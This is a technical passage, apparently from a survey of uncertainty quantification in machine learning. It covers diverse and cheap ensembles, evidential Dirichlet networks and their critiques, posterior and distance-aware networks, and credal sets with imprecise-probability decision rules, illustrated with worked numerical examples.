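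Repulsion adds a term to training that pushes ensemble members apart. Francesco D'Angelo and Vincent Fortuin (2021) showed in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that, with a suitable term, the members converge towards samples from the posterior as their number grows. Pushing weights apart may achieve little, because two networks can have distant weights and compute the same function. Pushing predictions apart avoids this problem but requires choosing the inputs at which to compare them. On training inputs, fitting the labels pulls the predictions back together, while far from the data the analyst has to guess which inputs will matter.

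Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled inputs from deployment or another new source for this purpose. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, introduced DivDis, which trains one network with several output heads. One loss term fits every head to the labelled training data, and a second reduces the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs. Suppose those inputs show cows and camels on grass and on sand in equal numbers. Two heads that both recognise the ground give identical answers, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If one recognises the ground and the other the animal, one head's answer gives no information about the other's, and the mutual information is 0. Two heads that always give opposite answers also have a mutual information of 1 bit, so the method doesn't reward a head for reversing another.

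*Agree to Disagree*, by Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues, introduces a more direct method, D-BAT. It trains models one after another and penalises each new one when it is likely to give the same answer as its predecessors on unlabelled inputs. For two classes, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the two models' answers would differ. If both models give "camel" a probability of 0.9, that probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 2.5 bits. If the second gives "camel" 0.1 instead, the probability is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.3 bits. When the unlabelled inputs resemble the training data, penalising agreement conflicts with fitting the labels, so the method works best when the unlabelled inputs are unfamiliar.

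Either method can reveal a hidden shortcut by making the heads disagree, but only if the unlabelled pictures include cases in which the two cues conflict. If all the camels in deployment also stand on sand, the pictures cannot be used to separate animal from ground. When the heads disagree, more information is needed to tell which one is right. DivDis uses a few labelled examples from deployment, and a single labelled camel on grass would be enough to choose between ground and animal. The amount of disagreement is a poor guide to how likely an error is, because training creates it deliberately.

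### BatchEnsemble as a cheap substitute

Five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one. BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2020, shares most weights among the members. Each layer has one common weight matrix, and each member has two vectors that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, ten separate networks need 10 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.02 million. Two studies from 2026 tested whether members that share so many weights still disagree usefully, and reached different conclusions.

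In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs and repeated every method with five random seeds. The next table gives results for the most severely corrupted test images and for images of house numbers, which serve as unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of ensemble member.

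| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers | Disagreement: clean / corrupted / house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 | 0.022 / 0.088 / 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 | 0.037 / 0.176 / 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.888 | 0.002 / 0.008 / 0.010 |

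BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network, and its members hardly disagreed even on house numbers. In small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the members' weights pointed in almost the same direction and their predictions rarely differed. Zamyatin and colleagues also proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to separate networks. This result alone doesn't prove that the members must behave alike, because a small part of the weight space can contain very different functions.

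Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that BatchEnsemble's uncertainty scores were comparable to those of deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data. They created a shift by moving every row with an extreme value of either of two influential features from the training data to the test set. On the California housing data, the two methods had about the same squared error under this shift, roughly 0.03 on outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. The variance among members rose from 0.001 for both methods on familiar rows to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble on the shifted rows.

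The deep ensemble's members disagreed more than BatchEnsemble's, but this did not make its uncertainty estimates more accurate. Its total predicted variance averaged 0.417, about 13 times the squared error, while BatchEnsemble's averaged 0.111. A single network underestimated its error, with a predicted variance of 0.044 and a squared error of about 0.29. A few extreme rows may dominate these averages, and the deep ensemble still had the best log score. On two of the classification data sets, BatchEnsemble's disagreement rose more than the deep ensemble's or started higher, so neither method was consistently more cautious.

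Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks keep BatchEnsemble's members from differing enough because they already reuse the same weights across an image. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the near-identical members in the fully connected MNIST networks. Training time may matter too. The original BatchEnsemble experiments trained larger image networks for 250 to 375 epochs, and the tabular study trained for 500. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference between their results and the original ones to scale, and leave tests with larger networks and longer training to later work.

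## Single networks that output a distribution over distributions

An ensemble needs several networks to produce a second-order distribution. Evidential deep learning trains one network to output that distribution in a single pass, but the ordinary labels it learns from don't determine how wide the distribution should be. Distance-aware networks instead base the width on how far an input lies from the training data, which works only if the network's features keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones.

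### Dirichlet outputs as counts of evidence

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors. For K classes it has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, with sum S. The average probability of class k is α_k/S, and increasing S while keeping these averages fixed concentrates the distribution more tightly around them. The parameters behave like counts, because if the prior is the flat Dirichlet, in which every parameter is 1, Bayes' rule adds 1 to a class's parameter each time that class occurs.

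Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to predict the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. They replaced the softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative, called each output e_k the evidence for class k, and set α_k = e_k + 1. Their uncertainty score is u = K/S, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the α_k. The score is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows. In a ten-class problem, evidence of 40 for one class and none for the others gives S = 50, a probability of 0.82 for that class and an uncertainty of 0.2.

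Dirichlet(1, 1) and Dirichlet(100, 100) both give heads an average probability of 0.5, and a softmax could output only that average. Dirichlet(1, 1) treats every bias of the coin as equally plausible, with u = 1, and is meant to represent a network with no relevant evidence. Dirichlet(100, 100) puts about 95% of its weight on biases between 0.43 and 0.57, with u = 0.01, and is meant to represent as much evidence as 198 evenly split tosses. Almost all the remaining uncertainty then comes from the randomness of the toss itself.

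Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the benefit by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high probability each time. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. When trained on digits and tested on letters, the evidential network also gave higher-entropy predictions than dropout or a deep ensemble, though evidential methods did less well in later benchmarks.

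### The training loss

Sensoy and colleagues drew probabilities from the predicted Dirichlet and minimised their expected squared error. For each class, with y_k equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, the expected error is

(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1), where p_k = α_k/S

The first term is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. For a given average prediction, more evidence shrinks the second term. A third term, λ times the KL divergence from the predicted Dirichlet to the flat one, is meant to push evidence towards zero on examples that the network cannot classify correctly. It exempts evidence for the correct class, and λ rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. Several later methods instead use log loss and penalise all evidence.

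### Why labels do not determine the spread

If the loss scores only the average prediction, Dirichlet(1, 1) and Dirichlet(100, 100) both have a loss of 1 bit, whether the coin lands heads or tails. No number of tosses can separate them, so which one the network outputs depends on its starting weights and the optimiser.

Evidential classifiers usually use a loss that averages the score over draws from the Dirichlet. On either outcome, this loss is 1.44 bits for Dirichlet(1, 1) and 1.004 bits for Dirichlet(100, 100). The concentrated distribution therefore has the lower loss after a single toss, and an even more concentrated one would have a lower loss still. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that without a penalty, the best output puts all its probability on a single point, however small the sample.

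The penalty prevents this collapse, but it then fixes the spread itself. For log loss with a penalty on all evidence, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the exact distribution that training aims for:

Dirichlet(1 + p(1|x)/λ, …, 1 + p(K|x)/λ)

Here p(k|x) is the true probability of class k. The formula resembles a Bayesian update in which every input has 1/λ observations, regardless of how many it actually has. For a coin, the observed frequency of heads replaces the true probability. The table compares the result with ordinary Bayesian updating from a flat prior when half the tosses land heads.

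| Tosses | Bayesian posterior | Evidential, λ = 0.1 | Evidential, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dirichlet(6, 6) | Dirichlet(6, 6) | Dirichlet(51, 51) |
| 100 | Dirichlet(51, 51) | Dirichlet(6, 6) | Dirichlet(51, 51) |
| 10,000 | Dirichlet(5,001, 5,001) | Dirichlet(6, 6) | Dirichlet(51, 51) |

This happens because the loss includes the penalty once for every training example, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the data. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior enters once for the whole data set, and its influence fades as data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues considered reducing λ as the sample grows, but objected that the analyst would then be setting the uncertainty from outside the model. Setting λ = 1/N reproduces the Bayesian answer for the coin, but with many different inputs it would give each one the concentration of N observations, even where training data are sparse.

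The sum S in Shen and colleagues' formula is K + 1/λ for every familiar input, so a perfectly trained network would give them all the same uncertainty score. The aleatoric part also depends on λ. For a fair coin, its true value is 1 bit, but the average entropy under the target is 0.99 bits at λ = 0.01 and 0.80 bits at λ = 1.

Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on increasingly large sets of images. Test accuracy rose, but the mutual information on held-out images stayed almost constant. Their formula doesn't exactly cover Sensoy and colleagues' original loss, because their analysis uses a version without the exemption for evidence supporting the correct class.

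Bengs and colleagues' coin simulation seems to conflict with this, since the spread did narrow as the sample grew. But the results depend only on the ratio of tosses to λ, as one would expect if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole sample. The entropy was 4.87 bits both with λ = 0.1 and 1,000 tosses and with λ = 10 and 100,000 tosses. Shen and colleagues also found errors in two of the 2022 paper's proofs, which treated the differential entropy of a single point as 0 instead of minus infinity. After correction, the theorem about small values of λ fails, while the other holds in a stronger form, in which the target never narrows to a point for any positive λ.

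### Could a better loss solve the problem?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether another loss could reward an honest second-order forecast, as log loss rewards an honest first-order one. Any such loss compares a reported distribution with a label, and the label frequencies a forecaster expects depend only on the mean of their second-order belief. Dirichlet(1, 1) and Dirichlet(100, 100) both give each label a mean probability of 1/2. Two forecasters who hold these beliefs therefore expect the same loss from any given report, so no loss can give each of them a reason to report their own belief rather than the other's.

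The 2023 paper also proves that, for broad classes of losses, some forecasters would expect a strictly lower loss if they misreported their beliefs. The paper explains this by noting that labels are draws from the outcome probabilities, so a network can learn those probabilities from them. Learning a distribution over probabilities in the same way would require draws of probability vectors, but each input has only one true vector. Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning needs a prior, which affects how much uncertainty the learner reports.

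In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) defined a reference distribution for checking the spread that an evidential network outputs. They drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how the predictions varied across networks. An evidential network trained on one of those sets should ideally output a similar spread. Jürgens and colleagues don't claim that this reference is the true epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the network and the training procedure.

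Their inputs ranged from 0 to 1, but all training inputs lay below 0.5. Without a penalty, the loss averaged over draws gave intervals of almost no width, and the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty widened the intervals, but they remained far from the reference, especially where there were no data. Scoring only the average prediction gave spreads that varied widely between runs on the same data. Varying the penalty strength λ from 0 to 0.5 did not remove the mismatch. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget for the training points, chosen through λ before anyone knows how much uncertainty the data support.

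### Replies and repairs

One defence is that many uses, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, only need to rank inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and think it probably explains the good detection results. Shen and colleagues add that evidential training resembles an existing detection method, which trains a classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated scores is large on familiar inputs and small on others. On CIFAR-10, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 always improved detection. At the smallest value, the target is equivalent to 10,000 observations for every familiar image, so the setting that detects best is unrelated to the actual evidence.

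Defending these scores as a way to rank inputs doesn't cover uses that depend on the size of the score. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, uses an evidential network's epistemic output to set how strongly a prior influences the reconstruction. The paper acknowledges that such outputs may be useful heuristics without being exact Bayesian uncertainties.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend a Bayesian reading in which evidence is a learned pseudo-count and 1/λ sets how much each observation counts. On this reading, u represents the spread of class probabilities that the network predicts for an input, which the paper calls distributional uncertainty. It doesn't represent doubt about the network's weights, which stay at one fitted setting. When S is large, the mutual information is about (K − 1)/(2S) in natural-log units, so it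 shrinks in proportion to u.

Liu and colleagues' framework lets the analyst set the strength of the prior, the default class probabilities and the loss separately, and its reported results are comparable to those of earlier evidential methods. It also includes several repairs from 2023 that can make training more stable, such as a prior of adjustable strength and a term that rewards evidence on correctly classified examples. They accept that the uncertainty still doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data, so their interpretation clarifies the quantity, but it still doesn't measure how much data the network has seen.

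Shen and colleagues propose a fix that changes the training data instead. They train several ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network learns from probability vectors, which ordinary labels don't provide. For example, if three networks give rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, a Dirichlet with parameters 3.25 and 4.25 matches their mean and variance. Bengs and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply to this method because it concerns losses computed from labels.

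This method, Bootstrap Distillation, was among the best at both detection and selective prediction in Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the sample grew. It requires several training runs, but prediction still takes one pass. The copied distribution inherits any error that the original networks share. The evidential network copies them only on training inputs, so it may not reproduce their disagreement on new ones.

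### Posterior networks

An evidential network has to extrapolate at unfamiliar inputs, and it can output high evidence there. In Grefsrud and colleagues' comparison, the evidential network was among the ReLU networks that were mostly overconfident far from the data. Prior networks, which Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced in 2018, address this by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs with a flat Dirichlet as the target. The analyst has to supply these examples, and Shen and colleagues found the results sensitive to the choice of architecture.

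Posterior networks, introduced by Bertrand Charpentier, Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann in 2020, derive evidence from density instead. A first network turns the input x into a feature vector z. A second component estimates p(z|k), the density of class k's training examples at z. If N_k training examples belong to class k, the Dirichlet parameter is

α_k = 1 + N_k p(z|k)

A density must integrate to 1, so it must be small over most of an unbounded feature space. Suppose we measure one feature on 600 cats and 400 dogs, and its values are Gaussian with a mean of 0 for cats, a mean of 4 for dogs and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

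| Feature value | Evidence for cat | Evidence for dog | Probability of cat | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 239 | 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 32 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.036 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The classes overlap at an input of 2, and the network has a fair amount of evidence there that the outcome is uncertain, but it has almost no evidence at an input of 12.

The evidence still isn't a literal count of training examples, because it depends on the scale of the features. With one feature, doubling the spread would halve each density, and so the evidence, for the same training examples. With ten features, doubling the spread of each would reduce the evidence by a factor of 1,024. Training can change this scale, and posterior networks use a loss with the same fixed target as other evidential methods. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for posterior networks on real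 images, and report that density models may work poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

### Distance-aware networks and feature collapse

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses distance without an explicit density. It keeps a centre for each class in feature space and scores an input for each class by exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the input's distance from that centre and l is a length scale. With l = 1, the score is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The class scores don't have to add up to 1, so a machine that sorts paper, glass and metal can give a battery a low score for all three, which a softmax cannot do.

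The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from Jeremiah Liu and colleagues in the same year, replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty returns to its prior value far from the training features.

Each of these methods measures distance after the network has transformed the input, and ordinary training doesn't require the network to keep new inputs apart from old ones. In feature collapse, the network maps an unfamiliar input onto the features of familiar ones. For example, regularised training gives a weight of zero to the warning light that was off throughout training, so turning it on changes neither the features nor any distance or density computed from them. Collapse can also affect inputs that vary in training, because a classifier can discard any difference that doesn't help to separate its classes.

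Distance-aware networks constrain the features to limit this. DUQ penalises features that respond too little or too much to changes in the input. SNGP uses residual blocks, which output h + g(h) for an input h, and limits the weights in g. If g changes by at most c times the change in h, with c below 1, then

(1 − c) × distance before ≤ distance after ≤ (1 + c) × distance before

No block can then map two different inputs to the same output, but the guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks can shrink a distance by a factor of about a thousand. With c = 0.1, they keep at least about 35% of it, but the smaller c restricts what each block can learn. The guarantee also requires layers that preserve dimension, because a continuous network that reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred features must map some different images to the same point.

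Preserving distances can also conflict with the task. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values but not the animal in it, so a good classifier should ignore the shift. A distance-aware network has to do this while remaining sensitive to unfamiliar changes, and it can't learn from the training labels which changes those will be.

### Familiar features, changed outcomes

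Even perfect features would not let the network detect a change in the relation between input and outcome. Suppose 9 of 98 past borrowers with the same income and debt defaulted. With a flat prior, the second-order distribution is Dirichlet(10, 90), which gives a mean default rate of 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Interest rates then rise, and the true default rate for such borrowers becomes 25%. New applicants with that income and debt have the same features and are no farther from the training data, so the network still outputs Dirichlet(10, 90). Its mean is now five standard deviations below the true rate.

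Label shift is easier to correct, but the correction requires outside information. If the clinic's posterior network learned from 50 flu patients and 950 others, it outputs Dirichlet(41, 96) for a patient with a fever, which means a 30% chance of flu. An analyst who knows that flu now accounts for 30% of patients can change the class counts to 300 and 700, which gives Dirichlet(241, 71) and a 77% chance. The bank can't make such a simple correction, because the default rate in its old records is wrong for the new conditions. It needs repayment outcomes from after the interest-rate rise, or a reason to expect a particular change.

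## Sets of distributions without weights

A flat prior on an untossed coin's probability of heads expresses a definite belief. It makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 in a hundred tosses equally likely, so the count is about four times as likely to fall outside the range from 40 to 59 as inside it. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no evidence for those odds. A credal set avoids this commitment by keeping the plausible distributions and dropping their weights. This leaves no average to act on, so people who use credal sets need other rules for betting and learning.

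### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many people do not treat ignorance as an even weighting. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or black. No single distribution for the second urn fits both preferences, because it would have to give red and black each a probability below 0.5, and the two must add up to 1.

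His other example uses one urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a prize for drawing red to the same prize for drawing black, which suggests that they think red more probable. They also prefer a prize for "black or yellow" to one for "red or yellow". Yellow wins in both cases, so this second preference suggests that they think black more probable than red. A second-order distribution over the possible proportions doesn't resolve the conflict, because for a single draw only its mean matters.

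A set of distributions resolves the Ellsberg paradox. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, so the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Someone who ranks bets by their lowest chance of winning therefore makes both popular choices, preferring red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

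Ellsberg relied on informal answers, and the pattern shows how people choose rather than how they should. The pattern violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg replied that some people kept their preferences after thinking about the conflict with the principle.

### Lower and upper expectations

Isaac Levi argued in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) that a rational person whose evidence doesn't single out one probability distribution should keep every distribution that is permissible given that evidence. He required the set to be convex, so that any mixture of two permitted distributions is permitted too.

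Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) develops the theory from the prices that people would pay for gambles. If a gamble pays f(y) when the outcome is y, and K is the credal set, then

lower expectation = minimum over p in K of Σ p(y) f(y)

upper expectation = maximum over p in K of Σ p(y) f(y)

The lower expectation is the highest price at which the person is sure to buy the gamble, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which they are sure to sell it. For a ticket that pays £1 if the untossed coin lands heads, these prices are £0 and £1. If the set contains only one distribution, the two prices are equal.

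The prices still have to be consistent. Someone willing to pay 60p for a bet that pays out £1 on heads, and another 60p for one that pays out £1 on tails, would spend £1.20 to receive £1. No distribution makes both bets acceptable, since it would have to give heads and tails a probability of at least 0.6 each.

### Three models and a bet

Suppose three networks give these probabilities for the same input:

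| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Interval | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

An analyst can turn the three distributions into a credal set in at least two ways. The convex hull contains the distributions and all their mixtures. The interval set contains every distribution that stays within the three class intervals. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) satisfies all three intervals, but no mixture of the models produces it. A mixture that gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 must put all its weight on model 1, which gives class 2 a probability of 0.3, not 0.2. The interval set has almost twice the area of the hull.

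A bet that pays 2 if the outcome is class 1 and loses 1 otherwise has an expected value of 3p − 1, where p is the probability of class 1. Under the average prediction this is 0.3, so someone who averages accepts the bet. Over the credal set, the expected value ranges from −0.4 to 0.8.

Under maximin, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, a person chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Declining has a lower expectation of 0 and accepting has one of −0.4, so the person declines. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Accepting is best if p is above 1/3 and declining is best if p is below it, so both are permitted and the person must choose on other grounds.

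Maximin can also select an option that E-admissibility forbids. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the options are £1 on heads, £1 on tails, or 40p for certain. Either bet could have an expected value as low as 20p, so maximin selects the 40p. Yet whatever the chance of heads, one of the bets is worth at least 50p, so no distribution in the set ranks the 40p first. Walley's own criterion, maximality, rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution, so it permits the 40p. If the person may also toss a fair coin to decide which side to bet on, that option has an expected value of 50p under every distribution, and both maximin and maximality reject the 40p.

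### Updating a set of priors

To learn from data, a person can apply Bayes' rule to each prior in the set and keep all the resulting posteriors. Walley worked this out for category counts in 1996 with the imprecise Dirichlet model. For a coin, it includes all Beta priors (two-outcome Dirichlets) that count as s imaginary tosses, however those tosses divide between heads and tails. After h heads in N real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between

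h/(N + s) and (h + s)/(N + s)

With s = 2, the interval runs from 0 to 1 before any tosses, from 0.42 to 0.58 after five heads in ten tosses, and from 0.499 to 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000. Its width depends on the amount of data, unlike the width of the evidential networks' target distributions.

The set must exclude some priors for this to work. If it contained every prior, some would be so concentrated around a given bias that the observed tosses would hardly move them. The interval would then still run from 0 to 1 after a million heads. Someone who represents complete ignorance by including every prior therefore never learns from the tosses, a problem known as inertia.

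Fixing s solves the problem but brings back a definite assumption, this time about the speed of learning. With s = 20 instead of 2, five heads in ten tosses leave an interval from 0.17 to 0.83. Another remedy is to discard candidates that predicted the data badly, for instance by keeping a bias only if its likelihood is at least 15% of the best-fitting bias's. One head then leaves biases from 0.15 to 1, and ten heads in a row leave those from 0.83 to 1. The analyst again has to choose the cutoff.

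### Dilation

New information can also make a set of probabilities wider. Suppose a friend tosses a coin known to be fair and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. The friend reports only whether the two results matched. The chance of a match is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for every q.

If the results matched, the fair coin landed heads exactly when the other coin did, so the probability that it landed heads is now q, the other coin's probability of heads. If they differed, the probability is 1 − q. Because q can be anything from 0 to 1, either report turns a probability of exactly 0.5 into the interval from 0 to 1. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed when this happens in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

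James Joyce, a defender of imprecise probabilities, argued in 2010 that the wider interval can be the right response. After the report, a bet on the fair coin is also a bet on the unknown one, about which the person has no evidence.

This defence leaves a practical problem. Suppose a ticket costs 40p and pays £1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the report, buying it has an expected profit of 10p. After either report, the lower expectation is a loss of 40p, so under maximin the person declines. They would therefore pay to avoid hearing free information, which someone with a single distribution never needs to do. They could commit beforehand to buying the ticket whatever the report, because that plan has an expected profit of 10p for every q. But they would then have to buy the ticket after the report, when maximin rejects the purchase.

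### Elga's case for sharp probabilities

Adam Elga raised a related objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Someone is offered two bets on a hypothesis H, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 for certain.

Suppose the person's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The first bet's expected value then lies between −$5 and $12.50, and the second's between −$7.50 and $10. When each bet is considered separately, maximin rejects both and E-admissibility permits rejecting both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single probability p for H accepts the first bet if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so they always accept at least one.

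The natural reply is to evaluate whole plans. Under every distribution, accepting both bets is better than rejecting both, so no sensible rule for plans would permit doing the latter. Elga anticipated this reply and objected that a person who has rejected the first bet faces the second with the same payoffs as someone who was never offered the first. If only the person who rejected the first bet must accept the second, their choice depends on a bet that can no longer affect them. Some defenders of sets accept this dependence as a consequence of following a plan.

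Elga's argument is stronger against particular rules for acting on a set than against sets as descriptions of evidence. An analyst can report the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 and still bet using a single probability chosen from it. This avoids losing the $5, but choosing that probability requires much the same commitment that the set was meant to avoid.

### Learning sets from ensembles

Analysts can train Bayesian networks under a set of priors, but most learned credal sets come from an ensemble, often as an interval of probabilities for each class, as in the three-class example. One badly trained network can widen the range, so credal ensembling, a 2025 method, lets the analyst discard outlying predictions before forming the intervals.

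Wider intervals are useful only if the networks disagree for a relevant reason. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their random initialization, so their disagreement mostly measures sensitivity to the training process. The paper's method, CreDRO, instead trains each member under a different assumption about how far deployment data may differ from training data.

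CreDRO does this with a form of distributionally robust training, which prepares a model for the worst case within a range of shifts. Each member learns only from the examples with the highest loss in each batch, and the share of examples used differs between members. With five members, the default shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, the last of which is the same as ordinary training. The high-loss examples may come from groups that are rare in the training data but more common in deployment.

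The experiments measured the effect of this training separately from the effect of using sets. With 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ensemble scored by mutual information had an AUROC of 0.906 for detecting CIFAR-100 images. Changing only the training raised the AUROC to 0.916. Using interval sets scored by their range of entropies, with ordinary training, also raised it to 0.916. Making both changes raised it to 0.925.

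Interval sets also detected unfamiliar images slightly better than convex hulls of the same predictions. The distributions that only the interval sets contain, such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in the earlier example, increased the measured uncertainty more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

It is less clear that the assumed shifts explain the gain. Raising the smallest share from 50% to 90% hardly changed the results, even though all the members then assume a mild shift. But when some training labels were wrong, choosing the hardest examples worked better than choosing at random. With 10% of the labels corrupted, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.871 for CreDRO and 0.849 for the random version.

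CreDRO also had almost no advantage over ordinary ensembles in a later comparison by Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. On CIFAR-100, CreDRO and intervals from an ordinary ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.918. On house numbers, CreDRO scored 0.972 and the ensemble intervals 0.971. Credal Bayesian networks, which use a set of priors, did worse, with 0.867 on CIFAR-100 and 0.892 on house numbers.

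### Sets that grow away from the data

Löhr and colleagues argue that in all these methods the width of the set depends on how the models were trained rather than on the input. Their method, CreWare, uses a trained network's features to compare each new input with the training examples. It gives every training example a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance from the input. The evidence for class k, e_k, is the sum of the weights of the training examples in that class, and e is the total over all classes. The local estimate of the probability of class k is p̂(k) = e_k/e.

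CreWare then keeps every distribution p that explains the nearby examples nearly as well as p̂ does. More precisely, its likelihood must be at least a fraction α of the likelihood of p̂, which is equivalent to

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

Less evidence permits a larger divergence and so a larger set. Suppose there are two classes, p̂ gives each a probability of 0.5, and α is 0.95. With evidence of 1,000, the interval for each class runs from 0.495 to 0.505. With evidence of 10, it runs from 0.45 to 0.55, and with evidence of 0.1, from 0.10 to 0.90.

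The researchers tested this on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images, with 11 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. They measured the size of a set by the average width of its class intervals, which would be 0.3 in the three-class example. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy fell sharply, but the sets from existing credal methods barely grew, while CreWare's grew substantially. CreWare also had the highest AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, 0.931 on CIFAR-100 and 0.980 on house numbers.

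A set that grows as accuracy falls is a useful warning, but it may still exclude the true distribution. Löhr and colleagues checked for this on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, treating the distribution of human labels as the true one, and CreWare was competitive. They report no such check on corrupted images. Feature collapse can also keep CreWare's sets too narrow, as it can with posterior networks, and the researchers say the method's dependence on features needs closer study.

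Their decision rule combines maximin with a second kind of caution. Conditional value-at-risk is the average of the worst losses, for example the worst 5%. The rule chooses the prediction p̃ that minimises

maximum over q in the set of E_q[(loss of p̃ − v)₊]

where only the part of the loss above a threshold v counts, and held-out data determine v. If all of the loss counts and the loss is log loss, the rule selects the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. In the three-class example, that is (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). On corrupted tissue images, CreWare with this rule equalled or beat the alternatives on the average of the worst losses. It gave up a little average performance when corruption was mild and had the better average when it was severe.

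A simulated drive shows why a set of distributions is useful. The short route crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, and a long detour avoids them. About 27% of drives on the short route end in a crash, but its expected reward is still higher than the detour's (20.4 versus 14). The planning agent has only a fixed record of earlier crossings. If the record contains no crashes, the best estimate of the crash probability is 0, and an agent that uses that estimate takes the short route even if it is designed to avoid the worst outcomes.

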